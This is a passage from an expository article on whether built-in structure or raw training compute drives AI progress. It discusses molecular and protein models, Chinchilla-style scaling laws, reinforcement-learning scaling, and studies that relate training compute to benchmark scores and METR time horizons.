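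Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried to teach the plain network the symmetry by penalizing predictions that did not rotate with the molecule. The network's exponent with respect to compute stayed the same, but training took six times as much compute. When they reused a small dataset 100 times, augmentation prevented overfitting, but eSEN's lead kept growing.

The network without built-in symmetry is a serious weakness in these results. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had trouble keeping ordinary transformers stable during training, so they used a plain message-passing network, which performed worse when they made it deeper. Its flat slope may reflect poor design as well as missing symmetry. The four networks also differ in other ways, such as how many atoms affect each message. Comparing versions of eSEN avoids these problems. The exponent rose when the researchers allowed more detailed directional quantities,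 but all of these versions had some symmetry-related structure. All the models fitted on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory.

In *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in an attention-based network. They trained it with explicit information about the angles and distances between atoms, then trained it again without that information. The table shows how much the error changed when the information was removed.

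| Parameters | Training examples | Change in force error | Change in energy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | +9% | +20% |
| 85 million | 4 million | +10% | +8% |
| 35 million | 102 million | +9% | +15% |
| 85 million | 102 million | +3% | −4% |

The explicit geometry became nearly useless only when both the model and the dataset were large. For forces, increasing just one of them made almost no difference. The claim that the benefit disappears with scale therefore rests mainly on the last row. The practical case for removing the geometry is still strong, because the simpler network ran about 3.6 times as fast at that size. Also removing the attention between all pairs of atoms, a more general part of the design, raised the simpler network's energy error by a further 50%.

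Qu and colleagues did not test equivariance itself, since none of the versions had full rotational symmetry built in. They also used only two model sizes and two datasets. Training on the larger dataset used about three times as many examples, counting repeats, so compute and variety of data increased together.

A transformer can start with almost no built-in chemistry. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave a transformer only the types and coordinates of the atoms, plus overall properties such as electric charge. After training, the attention between two atoms in the early layers fell roughly with the inverse square of the distance between them, as electrostatic forces do. It dropped off at about 6 to 12 ångströms, a range that designers of conventional networks often set by hand. The resemblance doesn't prove that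 the network learned the physical law, because attention is not a force.

Their scaling results are more relevant to the bitter lesson. Formulas fitted to transformers with up to 90 million parameters correctly predicted the performance of one with 306 million. Kreiman and colleagues also report that a version with a billion parameters was about as accurate as a physics-based network trained on the same data with the same compute. This casts doubt on whether networks without built-in symmetry must fall behind as fast as the plain network did in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study. But a comparison at one compute budget doesn't show which kind of network improves faster as compute increases.

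Some physical laws seem more useful to build in than others. Energy conservation requires the forces to follow from how the energy changes as the atoms move. Many developers let the network predict forces directly because it is faster, but a simulated molecule can then gain or lose energy for no physical reason. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that networks without built-in rotational symmetry matched those with it at scale. Networks without built-in energy conservation often did worse in later use even when their test errors were just as low, so average test error can miss part of the benefit of building in a law.

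Qu and colleagues kept energy conservation for this reason. They also designed the network so that its predictions don't depend on where the molecule is or the order in which its atoms are listed, and so that energies add up correctly for separate groups of atoms. The network is general compared with others in its field, but it still has this physical knowledge built in.

*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) calls the choice between building in equivariance and learning it "an ongoing debate". Faster software has weakened the argument that equivariant networks need too much compute. The equivariant models in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) combine high accuracy with leading speeds, even after training on very large datasets.

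### Protein structure

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind described in 2021, uses a protein's amino acid sequence and evolutionary alignments, which line up the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two positions in a protein tend to mutate together, they are probably close to each other in the folded shape.

The network keeps a table of information about every pair of amino acids. It updates each pair's entry using information about a third amino acid, since the distances between three points have to be consistent. Its final stage treats each amino acid as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation, and uses a form of attention that gives equivalent results however the whole protein is turned.

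AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described in 2024, dropped AlphaFold 2's rigid bodies and equivariant final stage. It starts from random positions for individual atoms and repeatedly removes noise to produce a structure. Training on randomly rotated structures helps it learn rotational symmetry. According to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), several other models of molecules and materials have also replaced built-in symmetry with this kind of augmentation, because it gives similar performance with simpler designs that need less compute.

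AlphaFold 3 kept much of the built-in knowledge. It still uses evolutionary alignments, though a smaller part of the network processes them, and it kept the table of pairs and the updates based on triangles. Dropping the rigid bodies had a drawback. AlphaFold 2's amino acids had the correct handedness by design, but when AlphaFold 3 was tested on small molecules bound to proteins, 4.4% of its predictions had a part that was the mirror image of the correct form.

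Comparing AlphaFold 2 with AlphaFold 3 isn't a controlled test of built-in equivariance, because DeepMind also changed the training data and the way the network produces structures, and extended the system to DNA, RNA and many other molecules. AlphaFold 3's success shows that a leading system can work without built-in equivariance, but the comparison doesn't measure how much compute an equivariant version would have saved.

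Other teams removed components that AlphaFold 3 kept. Meta's ESMFold (2022) replaced alignments with a language model that learned evolutionary patterns from millions of protein sequences, but it kept the geometric final stage. It was faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate on average. Apple's SimpleFold (2025) also replaced the table of pairs and the triangle updates with standard transformer layers, in a model with up to 3 billion parameters. It came close to AlphaFold 2 on common tests.

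SimpleFold comes closest so far to testing whether AlphaFold's success depended on its specialised architecture, and its results suggest that a general one can do almost as well. But most of its roughly 9 million training structures were predictions by earlier systems, including AlphaFold 2. It also relied on a protein language model like ESMFold's. As with Stockfish's first neural network, the training data reintroduced some of the knowledge that the designers had removed from the architecture.

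### Writing GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and writing a fast one takes a lot of expertise. In *The FIL Hypothesis*, Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) use this task to argue for built-in human knowledge. They think the bitter lesson will weaken in fields where feedback is slow. If each test of a proposed solution takes an hour, a million tests run one after another take 114 years, so a system can't learn by trial and error alone.

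The argument is reasonable for chemistry or medicine, although running tests in parallel would shorten the wait. In their experiment, Rozanov and colleagues asked existing language models to write kernels for 100 tasks and to revise them after each failure. But they did not vary the length of the feedback, and they built nothing into the networks. In the version with "inductive biases", the prompt depended on whether the program had failed to compile, crashed, given a wrong answer or run too slowly. If a program failed to compile, for example, the prompt told the model to "think carefully about how to solve the compilation issues". The order of the stages comes from human programmers, but the prompts contain no knowledge of graphics chips.

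The prompts made some models better at producing working code. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 33% of the tasks correctly instead of 21%, and a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters went from 2% to 12%, but a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters fell from 5% to 2%. The prompts had little effect on how fast the code ran, though speed is the reason to write a kernel.

A version of the 30-billion-parameter model with additional training on code solved 22% of the tasks without the special prompts and 23% with them. The additional training helped more than the prompts did, and the prompts added almost nothing to it, which supports Sutton's argument more than his critics'.

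### Why the slope matters

If the advantage from built-in structure never shrinks on a task, that counts against Sutton's prediction for that task, but it would not overturn the broader lesson. When the slopes are equal, built-in structure has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, such as 13 in the experiment with colliding objects. A developer can add the structure only once, but can keep reducing the error by increasing compute. The advantage can also disappear if the structured network runs more slowly or is harder to program.

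If built-in structure makes the slope steeper, the compute multiple grows with scale. According to Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's fitted formulas, the plain network would need about 490 times as much compute to match an eSEN trained with 10^16 FLOP, and about 34,000 times as much to match one trained with 10^17 FLOP. The larger figure is an extrapolation far beyond their experiments. If the trend held, human knowledge would become more valuable as computation increased, and researchers who relied on faster chips instead would fall further behind.

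Only Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study points clearly in that direction. In the experiments with images and with explicit molecular geometry, the advantage of built-in structure shrank or disappeared at large scale, while for colliding objects it stayed about the same. All of these experiments used far less compute than frontier models, and the colliding-object runs used at most about 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10^26 FLOP.

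To find out whether eSEN's built-in structure gives it only a head start on molecules or also makes it improve faster as compute grows, researchers would need to train eSEN and a well-tuned transformer on the same data, over at least a thousandfold range of compute, and measure actual training time as well as operations. They would also need to test both networks in long simulations, where violations of physical laws matter more than they do in an average error. If eSEN's lead kept growing, it would be an exception to the bitter lesson, though perhaps only for knowledge that experts can state mathematically, in line with Rezende's suggestion.

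## Experiments on how performance grows with compute

Researchers have measured how error falls with compute much more thoroughly for language models than for molecules or falling objects. They train many models with the same network design, training method and source of text, changing only the number of parameters and training tokens. They then fit a formula to the resulting losses. Because only the scale changes, these experiments are the best evidence that extra compute causes better performance.

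### Kaplan and Chinchilla

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, as long as the other two were not in short supply. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

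Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. OpenAI, where most of Kaplan's co-authors worked, followed this advice, and so did other developers. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

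Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded instead that as the compute budget grows, the best model size and the best number of training tokens grow at about the same rate. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. At every budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because very small models could not learn enough and very large ones had seen too little text.

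The two groups disagreed partly because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so a model stopped early still had a high learning rate and performed worse than it would have with a schedule of the right length. That made training on less data look less effective than it was. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also mention that Kaplan's models were small and that his team left some parameters out of the count.

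Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula far outside the range of their experiments by training a much larger model, Chinchilla. They used the same compute as for Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. As they had predicted, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

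### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues described their results with this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as in the 6ND rule. L is the loss. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and L is the average. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or 13.5%.

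E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. It isn't zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure how a sentence beginning "My favourite city is" will continue. A/N^a is the extra loss from the limited size of the model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. E, A, B, a and b are numbers fitted to the experiments.

The first published values were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the points in a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original values implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should have about 70 tokens per parameter, though Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 and their other two methods supported that choice. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead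 of adding them up. The published confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This version recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods. The standard error of each exponent is about 0.02.

### Why the best model size and the best amount of data rise together

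With a fixed budget C, the 6ND rule means that a developer who wants more parameters must accept fewer tokens. Suppose the developer increases N by 1% and reduces D by about 1%. The size term then falls by about 0.35% of its value, and the data term rises by about 0.37% of its value. The change lowers the total loss if the size term is clearly the larger of the two, and raises it if the data term is. At the best split, the gain and the loss cancel:

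a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Because a and b are almost equal, the size term and the data term must be almost equal too. If the developer gets more compute and uses it all for parameters, the size term shrinks while the data term stays the same, and further compute would lower the loss more if used for data. To keep the terms in balance, N and D have to grow together. Combining the condition with C = 6ND gives a best N that grows as C^0.51 and a best D that grows as C^0.49. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 3.3 times the parameters and 3.1 times the tokens.

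The table applies this to a budget close to Chinchilla's and to one ten times larger.

| | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of parameters | 74 billion | 240 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 1.36 trillion | 4.16 trillion |
| Loss that no model can remove | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0800 | 0.0531 |
| Loss from limited training | 0.0761 | 0.0505 |
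| Total loss | 1.973 | 1.921 |

Ten times the compute lowers the total loss by only 2.7%, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 13.9% to 14.6%. But the part of the loss that training can remove falls by a third. Both budgets are extrapolations beyond the experiments, whose upper limits of 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens would together require about 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

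Since C determines the best N and the best D, it also determines the loss of a balanced run. Substituting both into the formula leaves compute as the only variable:

L ≈ 1.817 + 2,710/C^0.1783

If developers use the same recipe and divide their compute well, training compute alone is enough to predict the loss. This is the strongest experimental support for using compute as a measure of AI progress.

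### Unbalanced runs

Compute lowers the loss only through N and D, so the prediction fails when a developer divides it badly between them. Every run in the next table uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The last column gives the compute a balanced run would need to reach the same loss.

| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Equivalent balanced compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 billion | 13.6 trillion | 2.028 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
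| 37 billion | 2.7 trillion | 1.978 | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| 74 billion | 1.36 trillion | 1.973 | 6.0 × 10^23 |
| 148 billion | 0.68 trillion | 1.978 | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| 738 billion | 0.14 trillion | 2.030 | 1.1 × 10^23 |

A model twice or half the best size does almost as well, but a size that is wrong by a factor of ten wastes more than 80% of the compute. For Gopher, the formula predicts a loss of 2.00, which a balanced run would have reached with about half the compute.

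Developers often train a smaller model on more tokens than the balance calls for, because smaller models use less compute every time they answer a question. The earlier example, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, has 214 tokens per parameter. The formula predicts that its training run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP reaches the same loss as a balanced run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. But it is about three and a half times smaller than the model with the lowest loss for the same training compute, so it uses correspondingly less compute for each token it writes. Ranking models by training compute would overrate this one, because it used 1.7 times as much as a balanced run would need for the same loss.

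### A fixed recipe and a rising price

Each constant in the formula is specific to one training recipe. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. At one level of loss the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at a lower level it needed 29 times as much, so the two have different slopes. When they removed four later improvements from the transformer, the slope barely changed. Researchers therefore can't use an experiment with a single recipe to predict how well the next recipe will perform with the same compute, or to determine whether better recipes contributed more to past progress than larger compute budgets did.

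The formula also implies that steady progress takes more and more compute. Halving the removable part of the loss takes about 49 times the compute, and halving it again takes another 49-fold increase. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a smaller amount than the one before. In the example, the first lowers it by 0.053 and the next would lower it by 0.035. Whether these diminishing gains in loss are also diminishing gains in usefulness depends on how loss relates to the tasks people want done.

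### From loss to performance on tasks

Models with the same loss usually perform about equally well, whatever their size. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots the average score on five tasks against loss for models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text. All the models fall on a single curve. Developers use this relationship to forecast scores in two steps. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Meta did this for Llama 3 by first predicting from compute how much probability a model would give to the right answers, then using an S-shaped curve to turn that into a score.

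The curve is needed because scores don't rise evenly with the probability a model gives the correct answer. In a multiple-choice test, a model gets credit only if it rates the correct answer above all the others. If the correct answer goes from 10% to 30% while a wrong one stays at 35%, the model has learned a lot but still scores nothing, and a further rise to 36% gets full credit. Problems with many steps have a similar effect. A model that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time solves 11% of the problems, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 60%. A smooth fall in loss can therefore show up in test scores as no progress followed by a sudden jump.

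Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often scores on individual tasks follow a predictable curve. In published results on 46 tasks, they found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and fell, got worse with scale, varied too much to predict or showed no trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse the ranking of two sets of training data. Some of the irregular results came from the design of the experiment. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models because their losses were too similar, but did in a group with a wider range.

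These results are compatible with the single curve, because averaging hides irregularities in individual tasks. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on single tasks varies considerably from one saved version of a model to the next, especially in small models, and cites earlier findings that averages over several tasks are more predictable. Compute therefore predicts a model's overall performance better than it predicts whether the model can do a particular task.

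Loss can also be a poor guide to performance on tasks that differ a lot from the training data. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that the loss of models trained on chemical data fell steadily with more parameters, data or compute, but their performance on later tasks varied widely. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that, even for ordinary text, models with identical loss can differ in accuracy, apparently because some training settings lead to solutions that are less sensitive to small changes in the parameters.

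### When text runs short

The loss formula assumes that every token is new. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and his colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. By the formula above, a balanced run that used all 300 trillion once would take about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, or 400 times the level the largest runs probably passed in 2025. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will reach that size in less than four years. A developer who trains on 214 tokens per parameter would use up the text much sooner, at about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

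Developers can train on the same text several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises a 2023 study of how much this helps. Up to about four epochs, repeated text was almost as good as new text. Further repetition brought worthwhile gains until about 16 epochs and no gains after about 40.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) explains a simple formula for repetition, which multiplies the value of a text by a constant δ each time the model sees it again. If δ were 0.9, four epochs would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or 3.4 epochs of new text, and endless repetition would be worth no more than 10 epochs. Under this formula the loss would level off, but in practice it eventually rises because the model starts to memorise its examples. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*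 (2026) therefore adds a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula. The penalty grows faster than the number of repeats, and it is larger for big models and small collections of text.

Training compute becomes a worse measure under these conditions. The 6ND rule counts a token in full every time the model processes it, so the compute for a model on its fiftieth epoch keeps rising while its loss stops improving or gets worse. Better methods can put some of this compute to use. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested how much models could gain from only 200 million tokens. It used stronger regularization, which discourages memorising, and ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained models. The best ensemble did more than 9% better on average across three benchmarks than the best model without regularization. The researchers chose these methods by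 loss alone and ran the benchmarks only at the end, so the result also supports loss as a guide to performance. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) likewise treats the number of models in the ensemble as a quantity to scale, along with their size and the number of epochs.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers now use much more compute than before for reinforcement learning after pre-training. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, this stage still used only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training.

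Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to look for a scaling law for this stage. They measured the share of new mathematics problems that a model solved, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than a power law:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling, the share the model would solve after unlimited training. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in the loss formula.) With a B of about 2, as in some of these experiments, the model makes 90% of the possible gain by about three times M, so further compute can add only the last 10%.

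Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 hours of a run and predicting the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. The ceiling depended on the training recipe. With one early version of the method, using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some choices that looked better at first did worse later. For example, training on fewer problems at a time gave faster early progress but a lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues connect this pattern to the bitter lesson, but they compared only general methods, so the pattern is evidence about judging methods at a small scale and not about built-in knowledge.

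Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a power law instead. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Larger models improved faster with compute, but the advantage of size levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. Training on the same problems 25 times did no harm, whereas pre-training data can be repeated for only four epochs with almost no loss. This is probably because the model writes new attempts each time, so only the problem repeats. The mathematics training barely raised scores in programming and science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

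It is hard to tell from the early part of a run where performance will level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to two runs of a 14-billion-parameter model. The two fits were almost identical over the first 200 steps. When they continued to nearly twice the compute, the run trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning. Predicting performance at twice the compute is also a much easier test than Chinchilla's, which used at least ten times the compute of any run in the original experiments.

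*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, as in language modeling, the best model size follows a power law in compute. It also describes an earlier measure, intrinsic performance, which rates a system by the least compute needed to train one that performs equally well. This measure is convenient for fitting curves, but it can't be evidence that compute tracks performance, because it defines performance in terms of compute.

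Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied pre-training and reinforcement learning together. They trained small language models on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with lower loss after pre-training solved more puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern.

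In a simulation based on the fitted curves, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as the total budget grew. All of these budgets were at or below 10^21 FLOP, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models. The fitted law needs separate compute figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning, because two chess models with the same total could perform very differently. A model that started reinforcement learning too early gained little from it because its pre-training was still weak.

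## Compute and capability across released models

Unlike the models in scaling experiments, released models also differ in architecture, data, later training and their developers' skill. The claim that training compute measures AI progress therefore also needs evidence from released models.

### A regression on 809 language models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from other reasons why some models score higher. Their data cover 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They calculated training compute with the 6ND rule and fitted this equation:

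ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

Here y is the score, corrected for lucky guesses. The period term has one of three values, depending on when the model came out, and captures improvements that all developers share. The developer term is the same for all models from one company. Ten major developers have a term each, and the others fall into three groups by how much compute their models use. The residual is the part of y that the other terms don't predict.

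The left side of the equation is the log-odds, or logit, of the score. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 50% has odds of 1 and a score of 80% has odds of 4. A score can't go above 100%, but the logarithm of the odds can rise without limit, which makes it easier to fit with a straight line.

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A score of 50% rises to about 69%, but a score of 10% rises only to 20%, and a score of 90% only to 95%. The standard error of the slope is 0.19, so a score of 50% could plausibly rise to between 60% and 76%.

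Mertens and colleagues also convert the other terms into compute. The period term for the last nine months of the data is 0.692 higher than the term for the first year. Dividing that difference by 0.789 gives 0.877 tenfold increases in compute, a factor of 10^0.877, or about 7.5. The same conversion gives the developer and model factors in the table.

| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 32% | How much of the variation in scores among all 809 models goes with compute? |
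| 80 to 90% | How much of the best models' performance does the equation attribute to compute? |
| 7.5-fold | How much more compute did a model need in the first period to match one from the last? |
| Up to 61-fold | How much more compute does a typical small developer need to match a particular major one? |
| 41-fold | How far apart in efficiency are models at the 10th and 90th percentiles, after removing differences between developers and periods? |
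| 5,000-fold | How much more compute did the best model of the last period use than the best of the first? |

The 41-fold spread is large enough that two models from the same company, released in the same period with the same training compute, could score 35% and 65%. A buyer could not tell from training compute alone which was better.

Some of the developer factors are very uncertain. Microsoft and Nvidia have factors of about 60 with small standard errors. OpenAI's factor is about 10, but its standard error is so large that OpenAI may have no advantage over small developers. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI. Mertens and colleagues also list teacher models as a possible source of a company's advantage. If a company trains a small model on the output of a large one, the small model looks efficient partly because the count leaves out the large model's compute.

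### Why compute explains both 32% and 80 to 90%

Mertens and colleagues added compute, period and developer to the equation in every possible order and averaged how much each one improved the fit. By this measure, compute accounted for 32% of the variation in log-odds, the developer for 14% and the period for about 7%. The three factors left the other 47% unexplained.

Compute's share is low partly because many of the models barely differ in compute. About 770 of the leaderboard entries come from only 211 base models, because people often fine-tune a published model and release the result under a new name. These versions usually have the same compute figure as their base model, so compute can't explain why one does better than another. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share is higher, at 45%.

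The figure of 80 to 90% comes from the best models alone. Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters had the highest score in the first period, 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the highest in the last, 84.6%. In the equation, compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. These shares are hard to interpret because compute on a logarithmic scale has no natural zero from which to measure a contribution. The change between the two models is easier to interpret. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, and the residual was 1.3 lower. Compute alone would have raised the score from 30% to 89%.

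Under the same equation, the importance of compute depends on which models are being compared. Many of the hundreds of models on a leaderboard have similar compute, so other differences matter more when choosing among them. Compute plays the main role in explaining why the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023, because their compute differs 5,000-fold and a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency is small by comparison.

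Well below the frontier, better methods mattered more. Among major developers' models, the training compute of the smallest one that could score 15% fell 50-fold over the period.

### Doubts about the frontier result

The frontier result depends on the slope of 0.789, which comes from models of all sizes. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models in half by compute, the slope was 1.096 for the lower half and only 0.467 for the upper half. With a slope of 0.467, 5,000 times the compute would add 1.7 to the log-odds, about two thirds of the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, whereas with 0.789 it would add more than the whole rise. Compute would still be the largest contributor at the lower slope, but better methods would have to account for much of the rest.

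The 5,000-fold growth is also doubtful. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study uses estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which imply about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an eighth as much. If GPT-4.5 used no more than Grok 4, frontier compute grew at most 630-fold, and with the slope unchanged, that growth adds at most 2.2 to the log-odds instead of 2.9.

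Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's estimates and again found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier. The best remaining model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 73.2%. But their figure for its compute, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion of its parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with only 37 billion active parameters, so the 6ND rule should give about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighteenth as much. With that correction and the same slope, compute's contribution to the rise from Llama 2 falls from 1.5 to about 0.5. The overcount may also help explain why DeepSeek appears to be the least efficient of the major developers.

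The published breakdown for this repeat analysis also contains an arithmetic error. Its parts add up to 1.2, but its stated total is 2.5, and the actual rise between the two scores is 1.8. The repeat analysis therefore adds little support for the figure of 80 to 90%.

The results are more reassuring on MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a collection of competition mathematics problems, where compute accounted for 75% of the best model's performance in the first period and 73% in the last. But the gains from methods were larger. Shared efficiency improved 11-fold, and the spread among models from the same developer was 186-fold.

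### Benchmark accuracy and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, plotted Epoch AI's benchmark results against training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5 it rose by about 17 points, though with much more scatter.

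These figures don't adjust for release date. Newer models such as Microsoft's Phi-4 beat older ones trained with the same compute, and they also tend to have more compute, so part of the 12 and 17 points probably comes from better methods. The plot also omits many of the best models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one ability score. The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. The predicted score is 50% when the two are equal and rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. The paper fits these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models were tested on some of the same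 benchmarks, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

Ho and colleagues calculated model ability without using compute data, which avoids the circularity of estimating compute from benchmark scores. They still found that ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Across all models with known compute, a tenfold increase in compute is associated with a gain of 0.51 on the paper's scale, almost half the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

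They also estimated the gain within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share a training recipe, so better methods can't account for the differences between them. The average gain within families was 0.39 for each tenfold increase in compute. About a quarter of the apparent effect of compute across all models therefore disappears when the recipe is held constant.

This is the most direct measure of confounding in these studies, but it is rough because each family had only four models and the slopes differed a lot. Llama 2's slope was about 10% below the slope for all models, while Llama 3.1's was about 45% below it.

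A single index also hides differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall ability, and worse on a benchmark for identifying places from images. Compute may be a good measure of the general ability common to most benchmarks, but a much poorer measure of what a particular model does best.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data with other statistical models. A time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score, but it covers a much narrower range of work. The measures broadly agree. Ho and colleagues'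 ability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and Epoch AI found that, when its published index was launched, 5 points on it corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

The blog post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combined METR's results with Epoch AI's compute estimates. Ten times the compute was associated with a time horizon about 5 times as long, and compute explained 73% of the variation. Among four GPT models alone, the factor was 3.2. According to the post, both factors mix the effects of compute and better algorithms.

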